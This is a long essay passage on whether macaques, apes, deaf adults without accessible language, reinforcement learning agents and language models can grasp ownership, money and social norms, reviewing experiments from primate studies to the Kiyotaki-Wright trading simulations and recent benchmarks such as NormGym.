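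In experiments, dominant long-tailed macaques generally let a subordinate keep a food container that the subordinate could carry away. They usually took the container if it was tied to the floor or trailed a string beyond the subordinate's reach. A string doesn't change who owns a container, but it makes the container easier to grab, so the dominant monkeys may have been judging how hard it would be to take. Hamadryas baboons respect possession in more situations, including when the possessor is merely close to the object, and perhaps sometimes when they remember that the possessor had it earlier.

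Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020), in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, removed the risk of a fight by putting two apes in separate rooms with an apparatus between them. Each ape worked for two pieces of food, wrapped in its own color of paper, by pushing them along a tube until they dropped onto trays that both could reach. In some trials, both apes could pull in the trays at once. In others, one had to wait 45 seconds, so its partner could take all four pieces without resistance. Fourteen pairs of apes took part, and fourteen pairs of four-year-olds did a similar task with gummy bears.

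| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own items, as a share of those taken, when both had access (%) | 42 | 54 | 93 |
| Own items, as a share of those taken, when one had access first (%) | 49 | 50 | 94 |
| Trials in which the one with first access took everything (%) | 85 | 95 | 4 |

The apes took their partner's food as readily as their own, even when both had access. When children took the wrong container, they handed it back more than half the time. Although the experimenter had avoided words like "yours", about 60 percent of the children's remarks about the task concerned ownership, as in "That one isn't yours", and the children hardly ever mentioned fairness.

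The children had some advantages over the apes. They were in the same room, so they could talk and protest, while the apes could not get at each other. By the age of four, the children had also heard many times that people should not take what others have earned, so the experiment does not show what a child would do without that upbringing. The apes in the experiment had no rule against taking food that another ape had worked for, although apes may still respect food that another ape is holding.

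### Monkeys with coins

Adam Smith wrote that nobody ever saw a dog make a fair exchange of one bone for another. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) describe teaching six capuchin monkeys to trade with people. A monkey entered a chamber with a tray of aluminum discs and handed them one at a time to either of two experimenters, who offered different foods. When prices or the number of discs changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases much as economists would expect of a sensible shopper.

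Responding sensibly to prices is not good evidence of understanding money, since rats and pigeons also respond sensibly to changes in how many lever presses a reward requires. A medium of exchange also has to be passed on, but the capuchins got their discs free and gave them only to humans. Because each monkey traded alone, none ever had to decide whether to accept a disc from another monkey.

One anecdote goes further, suggesting that one monkey paid another with a disc. In a magazine article quoted in Reason's *Lancelot Link, Secret Pimp*, Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt describe a chaotic moment when discs were loose in the monkeys' cage. Out of the corner of his eye, Chen saw what looked like one monkey giving another a disc for sex. But he glimpsed this only once and later tried to play it down, and the first monkey may have dropped the disc or let the other take it.

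Some animals may not even understand that a token stands for food. In *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, birds that had run out of tokens sometimes pushed other objects through the wire to the experimenter. They may have learned that handing something over brings food, or come to like handing things over. Researchers have seen similar behavior in ravens and capuchins.

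The most direct test of trade between animals used chimpanzees that had known symbols for different foods since infancy. As Brosnan describes it, each chimpanzee received some tokens that were useless to it but could buy food for its partner. The experimenter refused to exchange any tokens for food until the two chimpanzees had swapped tokens with each other. They learned to do this, and both got more food. When the experimenter stopped insisting, they stopped swapping within the first session, handed all their tokens to the experimenter, and got much less food.

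Chimpanzees can therefore manage the exchange itself. Brosnan suggests that they have no protection against a partner who takes a token and gives nothing back. A cheated chimpanzee cannot tell others, so only those who saw the theft could help. This gives language a smaller role than Searle does. It makes handing over a token safer, because people can warn each other about cheats, but it does not make the token money. The result is also compatible with the simpler explanation that the chimpanzees had learned to swap only because the experimenter demanded it.

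Apes find it easier to trade with people than with each other because people are generous partners. In other experiments that Brosnan describes, humans accepted any amount of one food in exchange for another. The chimpanzees learned to eat nearly all of the first food and hand back a crumb, or just a dab of saliva. Another chimpanzee would probably not accept this.

Long-tailed macaques around the Uluwatu temple in Bali snatch hats, glasses and phones from visitors, then give them back when someone offers food. No experimenter taught them to do this. Jean-Baptiste Leca and colleagues (2021) found in *Acquisition of Object-Robbing and Object/Food-Bartering Behaviours* that monkeys get better at it with age. Older monkeys also tend to hold out for more or better food when they have stolen something that people value highly. The habit is specific to this population, and young monkeys learn it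 partly from others.

Sunglasses partly serve as a medium of exchange for these macaques, which have no use for them and take them only to trade. But the humans who get the sunglasses back want to wear them, and Leca and colleagues do not describe monkeys paying one another with them. The exchange is therefore closer to a ransom than to a purchase with money. It works because the visitors recognize their own property, and the monkeys only need to know that people will give food for it.

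Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023), in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, confirmed that chimpanzees and bonobos do not spontaneously trade food with each other. But they did return the favor when they believed a partner had given them food on purpose. So apes are sensitive to how others treat them, which is necessary for a system of exchange but far from sufficient.

### Whose theft is it?

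Three-year-olds protest when a puppet takes a stranger's hat. Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012), in *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees*, looked for similar behavior in chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could punish a thief by depriving it of the stolen food. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the food had been their own, but not when it had belonged to another chimpanzee, even a relative.

Revenge requires only that the victim minds losing its food, as a nine-month-old baby does. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these chimpanzees did not treat theft as a wrong that concerned everyone. It is weaker evidence about chimpanzees in general, since they might enforce other rules that matter more to them than a stranger's food, such as rules about how to treat infants.

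Ravens may come closer to the three-year-olds. Brosnan cites the biologist Bernd Heinrich's report that bystander ravens attack a bird that has stolen from another. She takes this as a sign of a norm about possession, but the bystanders could also be trying to take the food for themselves. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing attacks on a raven that has stolen a piece of meat with attacks on one that has found an identical piece.

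Animals can conform to local habits. Erica van de Waal and colleagues (2013) gave groups of wild vervet monkeys corn in two colors, after making one color taste bitter. One group learned to eat pink corn and another blue, and each kept to its color even when both tasted good. When males moved to a group with the opposite preference, nearly all of them switched. These males adopted an arbitrary custom, but they may have taken the locals' choice as a sign of which food was good. Nothing suggests that the locals would have objected to a male who ate the other color.

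Philosophers and psychologists draw very different conclusions from evidence of this kind, and Gouvea summarizes two opposed positions, both published in 2007. Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello think the difference between humans and animals begins with more basic abilities than Searle does. Searle credits wolves that hunt together with a shared intention, whereas Rakoczy and Tomasello think even great apes lack the abilities that shared intentions require. They argue that apes do not imitate as human infants do, and that without this kind of imitation apes cannot truly cooperate or understand what a tool is for.

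Robert Wilson argues that many animals can assign statuses. His examples include play and the way wolves and other canids mark territory. A scent mark resembles Searle's line of stones because it is not a physical barrier, but other wolves may turn back when they smell it. Play has something like a context C, because a bite that would otherwise start a fight does not start one during a game.

Wilson's examples show that a boundary can work without a physical barrier or language, so Searle's parable of the wall is not enough to separate humans from other animals. But a fresh scent mark is also evidence to a neighboring pack that wolves who may attack are nearby. If the neighbors turn back only for this reason, the mark gives the pack that left it no right to the land. It works like the smell of smoke, which keeps animals away from a fire. Wilson's case would be much stronger if a pack kept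 out of marked land that it knew to be undefended, or if it drove intruders off another pack's land.

More recent authors try to study norms in animals such as ravens and monkeys without first deciding whether these animals have a concept of "ought". Evan Westra and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Animal Normativity*, suggest looking for patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially, for example by punishing those who deviate or rewarding those who comply. This definition would count more species as having norms, but some of their members might conform only to avoid being attacked.

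### Adults who grew up without an accessible language

Apes differ from people in much more than language, so their failures cannot show what language contributes. Some deaf adults provide a closer comparison. Deaf children who grow up among signers learn a sign language as naturally as hearing children learn to speak. But a child who cannot hear speech and has nobody nearby who signs may reach adulthood without a full language. Their difficulties come from lack of access to language, not from deafness.

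Susan Schaller, a sign language interpreter, describes one such man in *A Man Without Words* (1991). She met Ildefonso, a Mexican in his late twenties, in a class for deaf adults in Los Angeles. At first he copied every sign she made, without realizing that signs stood for things. Schaller stopped addressing him and acted out lessons with an imaginary student while he watched. He wept when he finally understood that things have names.

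Ildefonso had worked for a living and learned to fear the border patrol, so he had dealt with employers, pay and officials before he had words for any of them. His case shows that a person can get by among institutions without a full language, but not how he thought about them. He could have learned that certain men take people away without having the idea of a citizen, or he could have formed that idea on his own. After he learned to sign, he was reluctant to talk about his earlier life.

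He also introduced Schaller to other deaf adults who had no conventional language but told one another stories in mime. This complicates using his case to test Searle's theory, which requires only symbols in a broad sense. A man who can act out a story about an absent person already has such symbols. If he also understood ownership, his case would not contradict Searle's theory and would show only that a person can understand ownership without a conventional language.

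Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011), in *Number Without a Language Model*, studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf people who had developed their own system of gestures with their families. The four had jobs, earned money and had hearing friends. When they had to match or describe a set of more than three objects, they were often close but not exact. They could still judge the relative value of banknotes. A person can do this by recognizing the notes and remembering what each one buys, without being able to count out an exact sum.

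Other research in Nicaragua is more relevant to understanding acceptance, which involves thinking about what other people believe. Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola (2017) found that adult homesigners struggled with tasks in which someone acts on a false belief, despite having watched people all their lives. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language when it was new and had few signs for mental states. These adults did worse on such tasks than younger signers, but improved over the next two years as they learned more of these signs.

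Language seems to help people think about beliefs, and perhaps therefore to understand that money depends on acceptance. But the researchers did not ask the homesigners what would happen to a banknote if everyone stopped accepting it. The studies also had few participants, most of whom had little schooling. Some may have failed because they misunderstood the task, which is hard to explain without a shared language.

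Courts face this problem with higher stakes. In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), Theon Jackson, a deaf man who could not read or write and knew only limited sign language, was accused of robbing two women of money and goods worth nine dollars in total. Doctors concluded that he could not understand the charges or help in his defense, and probably never would. Indiana committed him to an institution. The Supreme Court later ruled that a state could not hold someone indefinitely only because he was unfit for trial.

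Jackson's case was not unique. Katrina Miller (2004), in *Linguistic Diversity in a Deaf Prison Population*, assessed the reading and signing of deaf prisoners in Texas. She estimated that up to half of them may not have received due process, because they probably could not follow the proceedings against them.

To be fit for trial, defendants have to understand the charges and be able to work with a lawyer. In practice, they need some idea of what a judge, a plea and a right to silence are. Someone could know that he should not take a stranger's purse and still not know what a plea is. He can see how people react to a theft, but he is unlikely to work out from watching a courtroom that he may refuse to answer, which most people learn by being told.

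These cases cannot show that forming such concepts requires language. The doctors considered Jackson intellectually disabled as well, and Miller's estimate relied partly on reading scores, which also reflect poor schooling. In assessments of fitness for trial, people have to explain what they know, so a defendant may understand more than he can express. People who grow up without accessible language also miss most of the explanations, arguments and gossip from which others learn about institutions.

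The homesigners' money counts as money because the hearing people around them accept it. A harder test of Searle would be a group that set up a currency or an office without a shared language. Such a group would be hard to find, because people who live together soon develop a shared language. When Nicaragua brought deaf children together in new schools in Managua from the late 1970s, their teachers had no sign language to teach them, and within a few years the children had begun to create one.

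## Can artificial agents with no human data develop money, property or rules?

Researchers can use software to test whether a group without a shared language could set up a currency. Recent studies use reinforcement learning, in which programs called agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agents start without language or examples of human behavior. If they came to use money, respect property or enforce rules, then those behaviors would not require language or a human upbringing. But researchers also design the agents' environment, and they can easily build part of the result into it.

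### Salt, grain and milk

In 1989, the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright described a model of an economy that cannot run on direct barter. It has three goods and three types of people. The model only numbers the goods, but names make it easier to follow.

| | Makes | Wants | Cost of storing what they make, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain farmer | grain | salt | 1 |
| Dairy farmer | milk | grain | 20 |
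| Salt maker | salt | milk | 0.1 |

Each person can store one unit of one good. Every round, people are paired at random, and each pair swaps goods if both agree. Anyone who gets the good they want consumes it, gains 100, and immediately makes another unit of their own good.

No two types of agent each want what the other makes. The salt maker wants milk, but the dairy farmer has no use for salt. If everyone held out for the good they wanted, trade would soon stop. The dairy farmer can prevent this by accepting salt anyway and later trading it to a grain farmer for grain, which makes salt a medium of exchange. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains that this pattern is an equilibrium in which, at any time, half of the dairy farmers hold salt and half hold milk.

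Grain farmers could also use milk as a medium of exchange, which Kiyotaki and Wright call speculating. A grain farmer who holds milk can get salt from any salt maker, and one partner in three is a salt maker. If he holds grain, he can get salt only from a dairy farmer who has some, and one partner in six is a dairy farmer with salt. The extra one-in-six chance of getting salt is worth about 17 a round, but milk costs 19 more to store than grain, so he should refuse it. If salt were worth 500 to him instead of 100, the extra chance would be worth about 83, and he should accept the milk.

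### Rules that pay each other

Kiyotaki and Wright assumed perfectly rational traders. *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy* (Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent, 1990) replaced them with 150 agents that did not know what they wanted until they consumed it. Agents of each type had 72 if-then rules for trading, such as "if you hold milk and your partner holds salt, offer to swap", and 12 for deciding whether to consume what they held. In the simplest version, the list included every possible rule along with its opposite. Each rule's strength started at zero, and the agent followed the strongest rule that fitted its situation.

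A dairy farmer who accepts salt gets nothing to eat until a later trade, so the program has each rule pass part of its strength to the rule used before it. When the farmer eats grain, the rule "eat grain" receives the reward and passes part of its strength to the rule for trading salt for grain. That rule passes part of its strength to "keep the salt", which does the same for the rule for accepting salt. Over many rounds, the reward for eating reaches the rules for the trades that led to it.

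These are the strengths of the dairy farmers' rules after 1,000 rounds. The rule for trading away salt also covered some other swaps.

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Eat grain | 49 |
| Trade salt for grain | 4.9 |
| Keep salt | 0.009 |
| Trade milk for salt | 0.002 |

By then, 51 percent of the dairy farmers held salt and 49 percent held milk, almost exactly as the theory predicts. In other runs, the agents started with random rules, and the program bred new rules from strong ones and deleted weak ones. These agents moved toward the same pattern more slowly.

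Marimon and colleagues also gave 48 of the agents a token that nobody could consume. The agents learned to trade goods for tokens and tokens for goods, and their trading matched the theory except in two situations that rarely arose.

The economy had 150 traders, fifty of each type, and QuantEcon points out that all the agents of one type shared a single set of rules. All fifty dairy farmers immediately knew whatever one of them learned, so the economy had only three separate learners.

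### Cheap to store or easy to spend?

The strengths of the dairy farmers' rules suggest that they took salt to avoid storing milk, although they behaved as if they took it because they could spend it. Hardly any of the reward for eating grain reached the rule that accepted salt. That rule won because the rule for keeping milk was worse, with a strength of about −11. A dairy farmer who refused salt had to go on storing milk at a cost of 20 a round, so taking the salt helped at once, whether or not anybody would accept it later.

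The same may be true of the tokens. They cost nothing to store, while the three goods in that economy cost 9, 14 and 29, so any agent that swapped a good for a token immediately cut its storage costs. When Marimon and colleagues used the original storage costs, with salt at only 0.1, the economy did not settle down. They suspect that salt was too good a substitute for the tokens. Low storage costs made it much easier for agents to start accepting tokens, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because agents would have been stuck with their tokens if nobody else had accepted them.

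Speculation is a better test, because a grain farmer who accepts milk takes on a higher storage cost now to make a later trade easier. When Marimon and colleagues raised the value of consumption to 500, theory predicted that grain farmers would speculate. The farmers accepted milk but then consumed it, although it was worthless to them, because this let them make new grain, which had a lower storage cost. Marimon and colleagues call these results "fairly inconclusive" and suspect that their agents experimented too little. A different learning method, which Marimon tried with John Miller, reached the speculative pattern in 25 of 30 runs, so the failure is not a general limit on agents of this kind.

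People do not find speculation easy either. In *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, Ochs and Duffy (1999) had volunteers trade in a laboratory version of the economy. The volunteers strongly tended to prefer goods that were cheap to store, even when speculating would have earned them more, and seemed to be guided mainly by past payoffs. Duffy (2000), in *Learning to Speculate*, reports that later software agents did better when milk cost only slightly more to store than grain. In one set of simulations, up to 89 percent of runs reached the speculative pattern, but only if some agents could also imitate others.

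The people in these experiments knew what money is, but they traded much like agents that had no concept of it. Success in this economy is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the concept.

### Tokens among strangers

Money can also help when the problem is trust rather than storage. In *Money and Trust Among Strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) gave people repeated chances to help an anonymous partner, who changed over time. Helping benefited the helper only if strangers later returned the help. People cooperated less in large groups than in small ones. The researchers then introduced tokens with no value of their own. Participants began to reward help with a token and demand one before helping, and they almost stopped helping for free. Cooperation was no longer lower in larger groups.

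In principle, the participants could have cooperated fully without tokens if they had all followed the rule of refusing to help once anyone had failed to. But Camera and Casari (2014) found in *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange* that people did not manage to exchange help in this way, though they did begin trading it for tokens. Jiang, Norman and colleagues reported in *Is Money Essential?* that tokens made people better off only where accepting them was an equilibrium.

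In *History Matters* (2026), two reinforcement learning agents played a similar game, taking turns deciding whether to give up a little reward so that the other would gain a lot. Neither ever helped without money, but both always helped when they had money balances and could transfer money to each other. The balances may have mattered partly because they recorded who had helped before. These agents were given a working payment system, whereas Camera's participants had to turn an object with no value into payment. But Camera's participants had used money all their lives, so they did not have to invent the idea either.

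### Is a medium of exchange enough?

Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025), in *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*, argue that models descended from Kiyotaki and Wright's model deal with the least interesting thing about money. Researchers start with a list of goods and use these models to find out which ones people will come to accept in trade, and they treat the answer as an explanation of money.

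In another tradition, the sociologist Geoffrey Ingham holds that money is essentially a unit for measuring value and a means of paying debts. The temples and palaces of ancient Sumer could use such a unit to distribute goods even where markets mattered little. Other scholars emphasize that governments create demand for a currency by collecting taxes in it. Ferraciolli and Araújo would like to see simulations of how people come to agree on a common measure of value, which is harder to program than a choice among three goods.

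The criticism applies to the 1990 simulation, where every swap is completed at once, so nobody can buy on credit or owe anything. The agents' tokens carry no rights, and an agent that refuses one does nothing wrong, so on Searle's account the tokens would not be money. Hindriks and Guala, who define money by its role in trade, could count them as money. Ferraciolli and Araújo also warn that the emergence of something like money in a model does not prove how real money arose. A simulation can show that trial and error is enough to produce a medium of exchange, but not that people developed theirs that way.

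### Markets without thieves

In the 1990 simulation, two agents swapped goods only if both offered to. An agent couldn't snatch a neighbor's salt, as a person can, or fight for it, as players in the ownership game can fight for a field. The secure possession their economy needed was built into the program, so the absence of theft doesn't show that the agents had learned to respect property.

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested agents without this help. The agents moved around a map with apple and banana trees. Half were apple farmers, who could harvest a ripe apple tree at once but had only a 5 percent chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. They received a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The other half were banana farmers, whose harvesting chances and rewards were reversed.

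The agents could announce offers such as "3 apples for 2 bananas". If two agents within four squares of each other had compatible offers, the program swapped their fruit. Under these conditions, the agents soon learned to specialize and trade. They settled on three apples for three bananas when apple and banana trees were equally common, and on three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common. On maps where prices differed from place to place, some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive.

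Johanson and colleagues then removed the offers and let agents drop fruit on the ground or hand it to a neighbor. In both cases, the agents soon stopped using the new actions. An agent that drops an apple does best in the short run by picking it up again and eating it, and an agent that receives one has no need to give anything back. Even with the offers in place, trade was less reliable when the program matched only offers that were exact mirror images, and 4 of 14 runs had little or no trade.

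The researchers left out money because they regarded currency as a human discovery that they should not give to the agents. They hoped that agents with more than two goods might one day choose one good as money, and said this would be a significant milestone for reinforcement learning.

### Around the campfire

A year later, agents in Garbus and Pollack's (2023) *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* learned to trade by dropping items. Four agents gathered fruit and greens by day. An agent earned a reward of 1 per step while eating both foods, but 0.1 while eating only one. At night, agents lost reward for being in the dark, so they gathered around a campfire, where they had little to do.

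For about 45,000 rounds of training, the agents stayed where they were, and then they began to trade. Two agents stood one square apart, each dropped half a unit of food, and they swapped places to pick up what the other had left. When Garbus and Pollack weakened the penalty for being in the dark, the agents stayed out to collect both foods themselves, and this kind of trade did not develop.

| | Johanson and colleagues | Garbus and Pollack |
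|---|---|---|
| How food changes hands | the program swaps it when two offers match | one agent drops it and another picks it up |
| Can an agent take food that another is carrying? | no | no |
| Can an agent take food and give nothing back? | no, when trading by offers | yes, once the other has dropped it |

The gap between the partners protected them from being cheated by each other. Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent and made it cheat, either by grabbing its partner's food without leaving any or by taking back its own food. In every pair, the partner went back and recovered its offer. These agents solved, without language, part of the problem that Brosnan thinks keeps chimpanzees from trading with each other, though they needed a very long time with the same few partners.

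They were less well protected against outsiders. A third agent, again controlled by the researchers, took food from seven of eight pairs. Some pairs stopped trading after a theft, while others ignored the thief. Trading also depended partly on the partner. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, the agent sometimes traded just as much with another agent and sometimes didn't trade at all.

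In one of the first five trials, the agents developed a stranger arrangement without any notion of an owner. An agent with plenty of greens dropped some for a second agent before trading with a third. When the researchers stopped it from dropping the greens, the second agent got in the way of the trade and tried to grab the food. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, one explanation of why foragers share meat, but it also resembles paying protection money.

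No agent could take what another was carrying, so the environment still provided some of the protection that property gives people. Beyond that, the agents defended only their own food, much as nine-month-old babies defend their own toys. The study does not describe any agent stepping in when a thief robbed another pair, whereas three-year-olds will step in to defend someone else's hat.

### A taboo on harmless berries

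Agents do punish others in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a 2022 study by Raphael Köster and colleagues. The agents collected berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate it received a visible mark, and others could punish it. Agents then learned to avoid the poison better, because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

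In another condition, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo. This "silly rule" had no direct benefit, but groups that had it earned more overall. It produced more offenders, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Once agents punished reliably, they learned to obey the important rule too. This result suggests one way that societies' many seemingly pointless rules could be useful.

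The agents punished others as third parties, which chimpanzees did not do when another chimpanzee lost its food. But the program rewarded them for punishing a marked agent and penalized them for punishing an unmarked one, so they need not have cared about the rule itself. The designers also decided what was taboo. If they had made a different berry leave the mark, the agents would presumably have gone on punishing marked agents, with no sense that the old rule had lapsed.

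### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) let the agents determine the content of the rules. Each agent could see every punishment in the group and used this record to train a classifier, a component that sorts behavior into approved and disapproved. Each agent also had a built-in motive to punish in agreement with the group. No designer had labeled any behavior as wrong, so the agents' early punishments shaped what the group later disapproved of.

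Garbus and Pollack describe Cleanup, a game used in this research, in which apples grow only if agents clear pollution from a river. Each agent would therefore prefer to pick apples while others clean. Agents can fine each other, but they learn to punish free-riders only when researchers add a further mechanism, such as learning from public sanctions.

Vinitsky's agents developed shared norms, which helped the group under some conditions but not others. Of all the agents described here, these come closest to treating a rule as binding, because they hold others to a standard that came from the group, even when the offense does not harm them. But the researchers had to give them a motive to agree with the group. Tomasello thinks children develop a similar motive by identifying with their community. If he is right, designers who add such a motive are building in something that children develop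 themselves.

The motive also makes an agent conform to the group, even when the group's rule is bad. It would punish a useful act as readily as a harmful one if the others did, and unlike a human dissenter, it has no way to object to the rule.

### If nobody took the tokens

In a sense, the norms in Vinitsky's groups exist only by collective acceptance, because a behavior is disapproved of only as long as the agents keep punishing it. If the group stopped punishing something, the new record would gradually retrain each agent's classifier. But understanding acceptance takes more than adapting this way. An eight-year-old who hears that everyone has stopped using a currency can say that it will no longer buy anything, without trying to spend it.

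The agents of 1990 were much further from this. Their program did not change the strength of a trading rule when a partner refused the offer, so if the whole economy had stopped taking tokens overnight, an agent holding one would have kept offering it. Like the preschoolers who thought that abandoned dollars would still buy things, it would have acted as if the token itself had the power to buy.

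Ferraciolli and Araújo mention a 2003 simulation model by Ayumu Yasutomi in which a good that has become money can lose that status. This shows that the agents' behavior depends on what the others do, which is true of any equilibrium, but it does not show that any agent could have predicted the collapse.

Researchers could test for this by training agents in a series of economies, each with its own token. In each economy, a signal would eventually sound and all the other traders would stop accepting the token. The agents would then enter a new economy with an unfamiliar token and hear the signal again. An agent that had only learned the value of particular tokens would keep collecting the new one until others refused it. If it stopped at once, it would have learned something more general, though perhaps only that the signal makes tokens worthless. To rule this out, the researchers could remove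 the signal and let the agent watch other traders refuse the token among themselves.

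## How well do language models grasp ownership, money and local norms?

The agents in these simulations had to discover trade and punishment by trial and error. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of human text, start with much more information. Their training data includes contracts, court rulings and complaints about stolen bicycles, though the models have never owned anything themselves. This makes tests of familiar conventions hard to interpret, because a model may have worked out its answer or may be repeating one from its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on invented rules that no text describes.

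### Forty-two disputes

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, wrote 42 disputes in which several people have some claim to the same thing. In one, a worker tilling another person's field digs up a jar of old coins. The researchers asked 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models to divide 100 points among the claimants, according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. The models, tested in August and September 2026, ranged from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

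If one person splits the coins 80–20 and another splits them 50–50, 30 points would have to move to make the answers match, so their similarity is 0.70. The average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models.

A model can match people this well without answering as any person would. Suppose half of a group gives all the coins to the finder and the other half gives them all to the landowner. Two people picked at random agree completely half the time and disagree completely the other half, so their average similarity is 0.5. A model that always splits the coins evenly also has a similarity of 0.5 to each person, although nobody in the group thinks the coins should be shared.

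In the experiment, models divided the points more evenly than people did. People split into distinct camps in 14 of the disputes, but the models did not split in any of these. The table gives the most typical answer in seven disputes, with more than one number where there were separate camps.

| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit woven from someone else's grass | the weaver | 90 | 80 |
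| A sword forged from someone else's iron | the smith | 14 or 70 | 70 |
| A tent that one partner bought and both used | the buyer | 51 or 100 | 70 |
| Amber that one person uncovered, but a wave carried off and another picked up | the second finder | 100 | 40 or 70 |
| A phone number reassigned by mistake | the first user | 0, 50 or 100 | 25 |
| A piano donated for a music class that never took place | the donor | 85 | 15 or 60 |
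| An inherited cottage where a stranger has lived for years | the heir | 89 | 45 |

The models picked up some of the considerations that people use. Both people and models favored the maker of the grass rabbit, as preschoolers tend to in such cases, and both favored the maker less when the material was gold. But this shift was about 43 points in people and 21 in models.

Newer models' answers were not consistently closer to people's. On a measure that compares the whole spread of answers, Qwen 3.8 Max came closest and GPT-4o mini was among the furthest away, but Claude Opus 4.8 was further away than the older GPT-5.

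### The neighbors' opinion

In the table, people and models disagree most about the cottage. The heir has kept the documents. The stranger moved in, believing the cottage was abandoned, and has spent many years repairing it and paying for its upkeep. The neighbors have gradually come to regard the stranger as the owner. People still gave the heir 89 points, while models slightly favored the stranger.

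Xiao and colleagues also compared related disputes that differed in whether others recognized a later holder as the owner. When others did, models gave that holder 16 more points than when they didn't, while people gave about 4 fewer.

On Searle's account, a community that accepts a general rule can still be wrong about a particular case, as the neighbors of the murderer in Barry Smith's example were. If the cottage's neighbors accept the usual rules of inheritance but have never heard of the heir, their opinion should count for little. On this reading, people's answers reflected the role of acceptance better than the models' answers did, even though the models' answers seem at first to fit Searle's view more closely.

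The two groups may also have relied on different rules. In England and much of the United States, someone who openly occupies land for long enough can become its legal owner, but Chinese law has no such general rule. Models trained on both English and Chinese texts may have mixed the two approaches, although they were instructed not to treat the task as a test of legal knowledge. Their tendency to split the points also pulls any answer toward the middle.

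The comparison cannot show which reading is right, because the related disputes differed in other details besides recognition. A better experiment would keep the cottage's history fixed and separately vary whether the neighbors think the stranger owns it and whether the village has a rule that long occupation confers ownership. A respondent who understood acceptance should shift few points after the first change and many after the second.

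### A newcomer in the café

In a test of unfamiliar rules, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer in a simulated café where a hidden rule applies to everyone. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and on each turn can move one square on a grid or wait. The 50 possible rules are all arbitrary. For example, customers may have to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag or sit in the area reserved for their shirt color.

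Nothing physically prevents a customer from breaking the rule, but an offender loses 20 points, twice the reward for completing one part of the errand, and is marked for one turn with a red X visible to everyone. At least one of the other customers ignores the rule, so the newcomer can also learn from seeing others punished.

The newcomer spends 200 turns in the café and writes down its best guess at the rule as it goes. The researchers then freeze the guess and give the newcomer six new errands, three in the café and three in another place, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each errand so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes the errand without ever breaking the rule.

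| Newcomer | Success in the café (%) | Success elsewhere (%) | Errand completed in the café, ignoring violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best agent trained from scratch | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Best person for each rule | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

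The last column gives half credit for completing one of an errand's two parts. Four smaller language models succeeded on at most 4 percent of errands. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was finding out the rule. By October 2026 OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

The models' guesses improved most after the models themselves were sanctioned, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed that customers must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief after seeing 173 such moves go unpunished, but revised it after being penalized for one of its own moves.

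The 173 unpunished moves should have been enough to reject this particular belief, even though compliance is often weak evidence, because a customer who leaves by the left door may just have been sitting near it. Part of the explanation may be the memory that the researchers gave the models, which held the last ten turns plus up to five earlier turns with a sanction. Most of the evidence from compliance therefore soon disappeared. A model could also read in the prompt when it had been sanctioned itself, but it had to spot the X on another customer in a picture. A model with a full record of everyone's moves might learn more from watching.

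Models also inferred rules that did not exist. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 percent were invented, such as a ban on standing near a doorway. Three-year-olds made a similar mistake with the snail shell, but after only one example of the behavior and no sanction.

For the human figure of 88 percent, Li and colleagues used the best performance on each rule rather than the average. Fifty people each attempted two rules from a set of 25, so each rule had about four attempts. If every attempt had a 41 percent chance of success, the best of four would succeed 88 percent of the time. The figure shows that people can solve most of these puzzles, as the researchers intended, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

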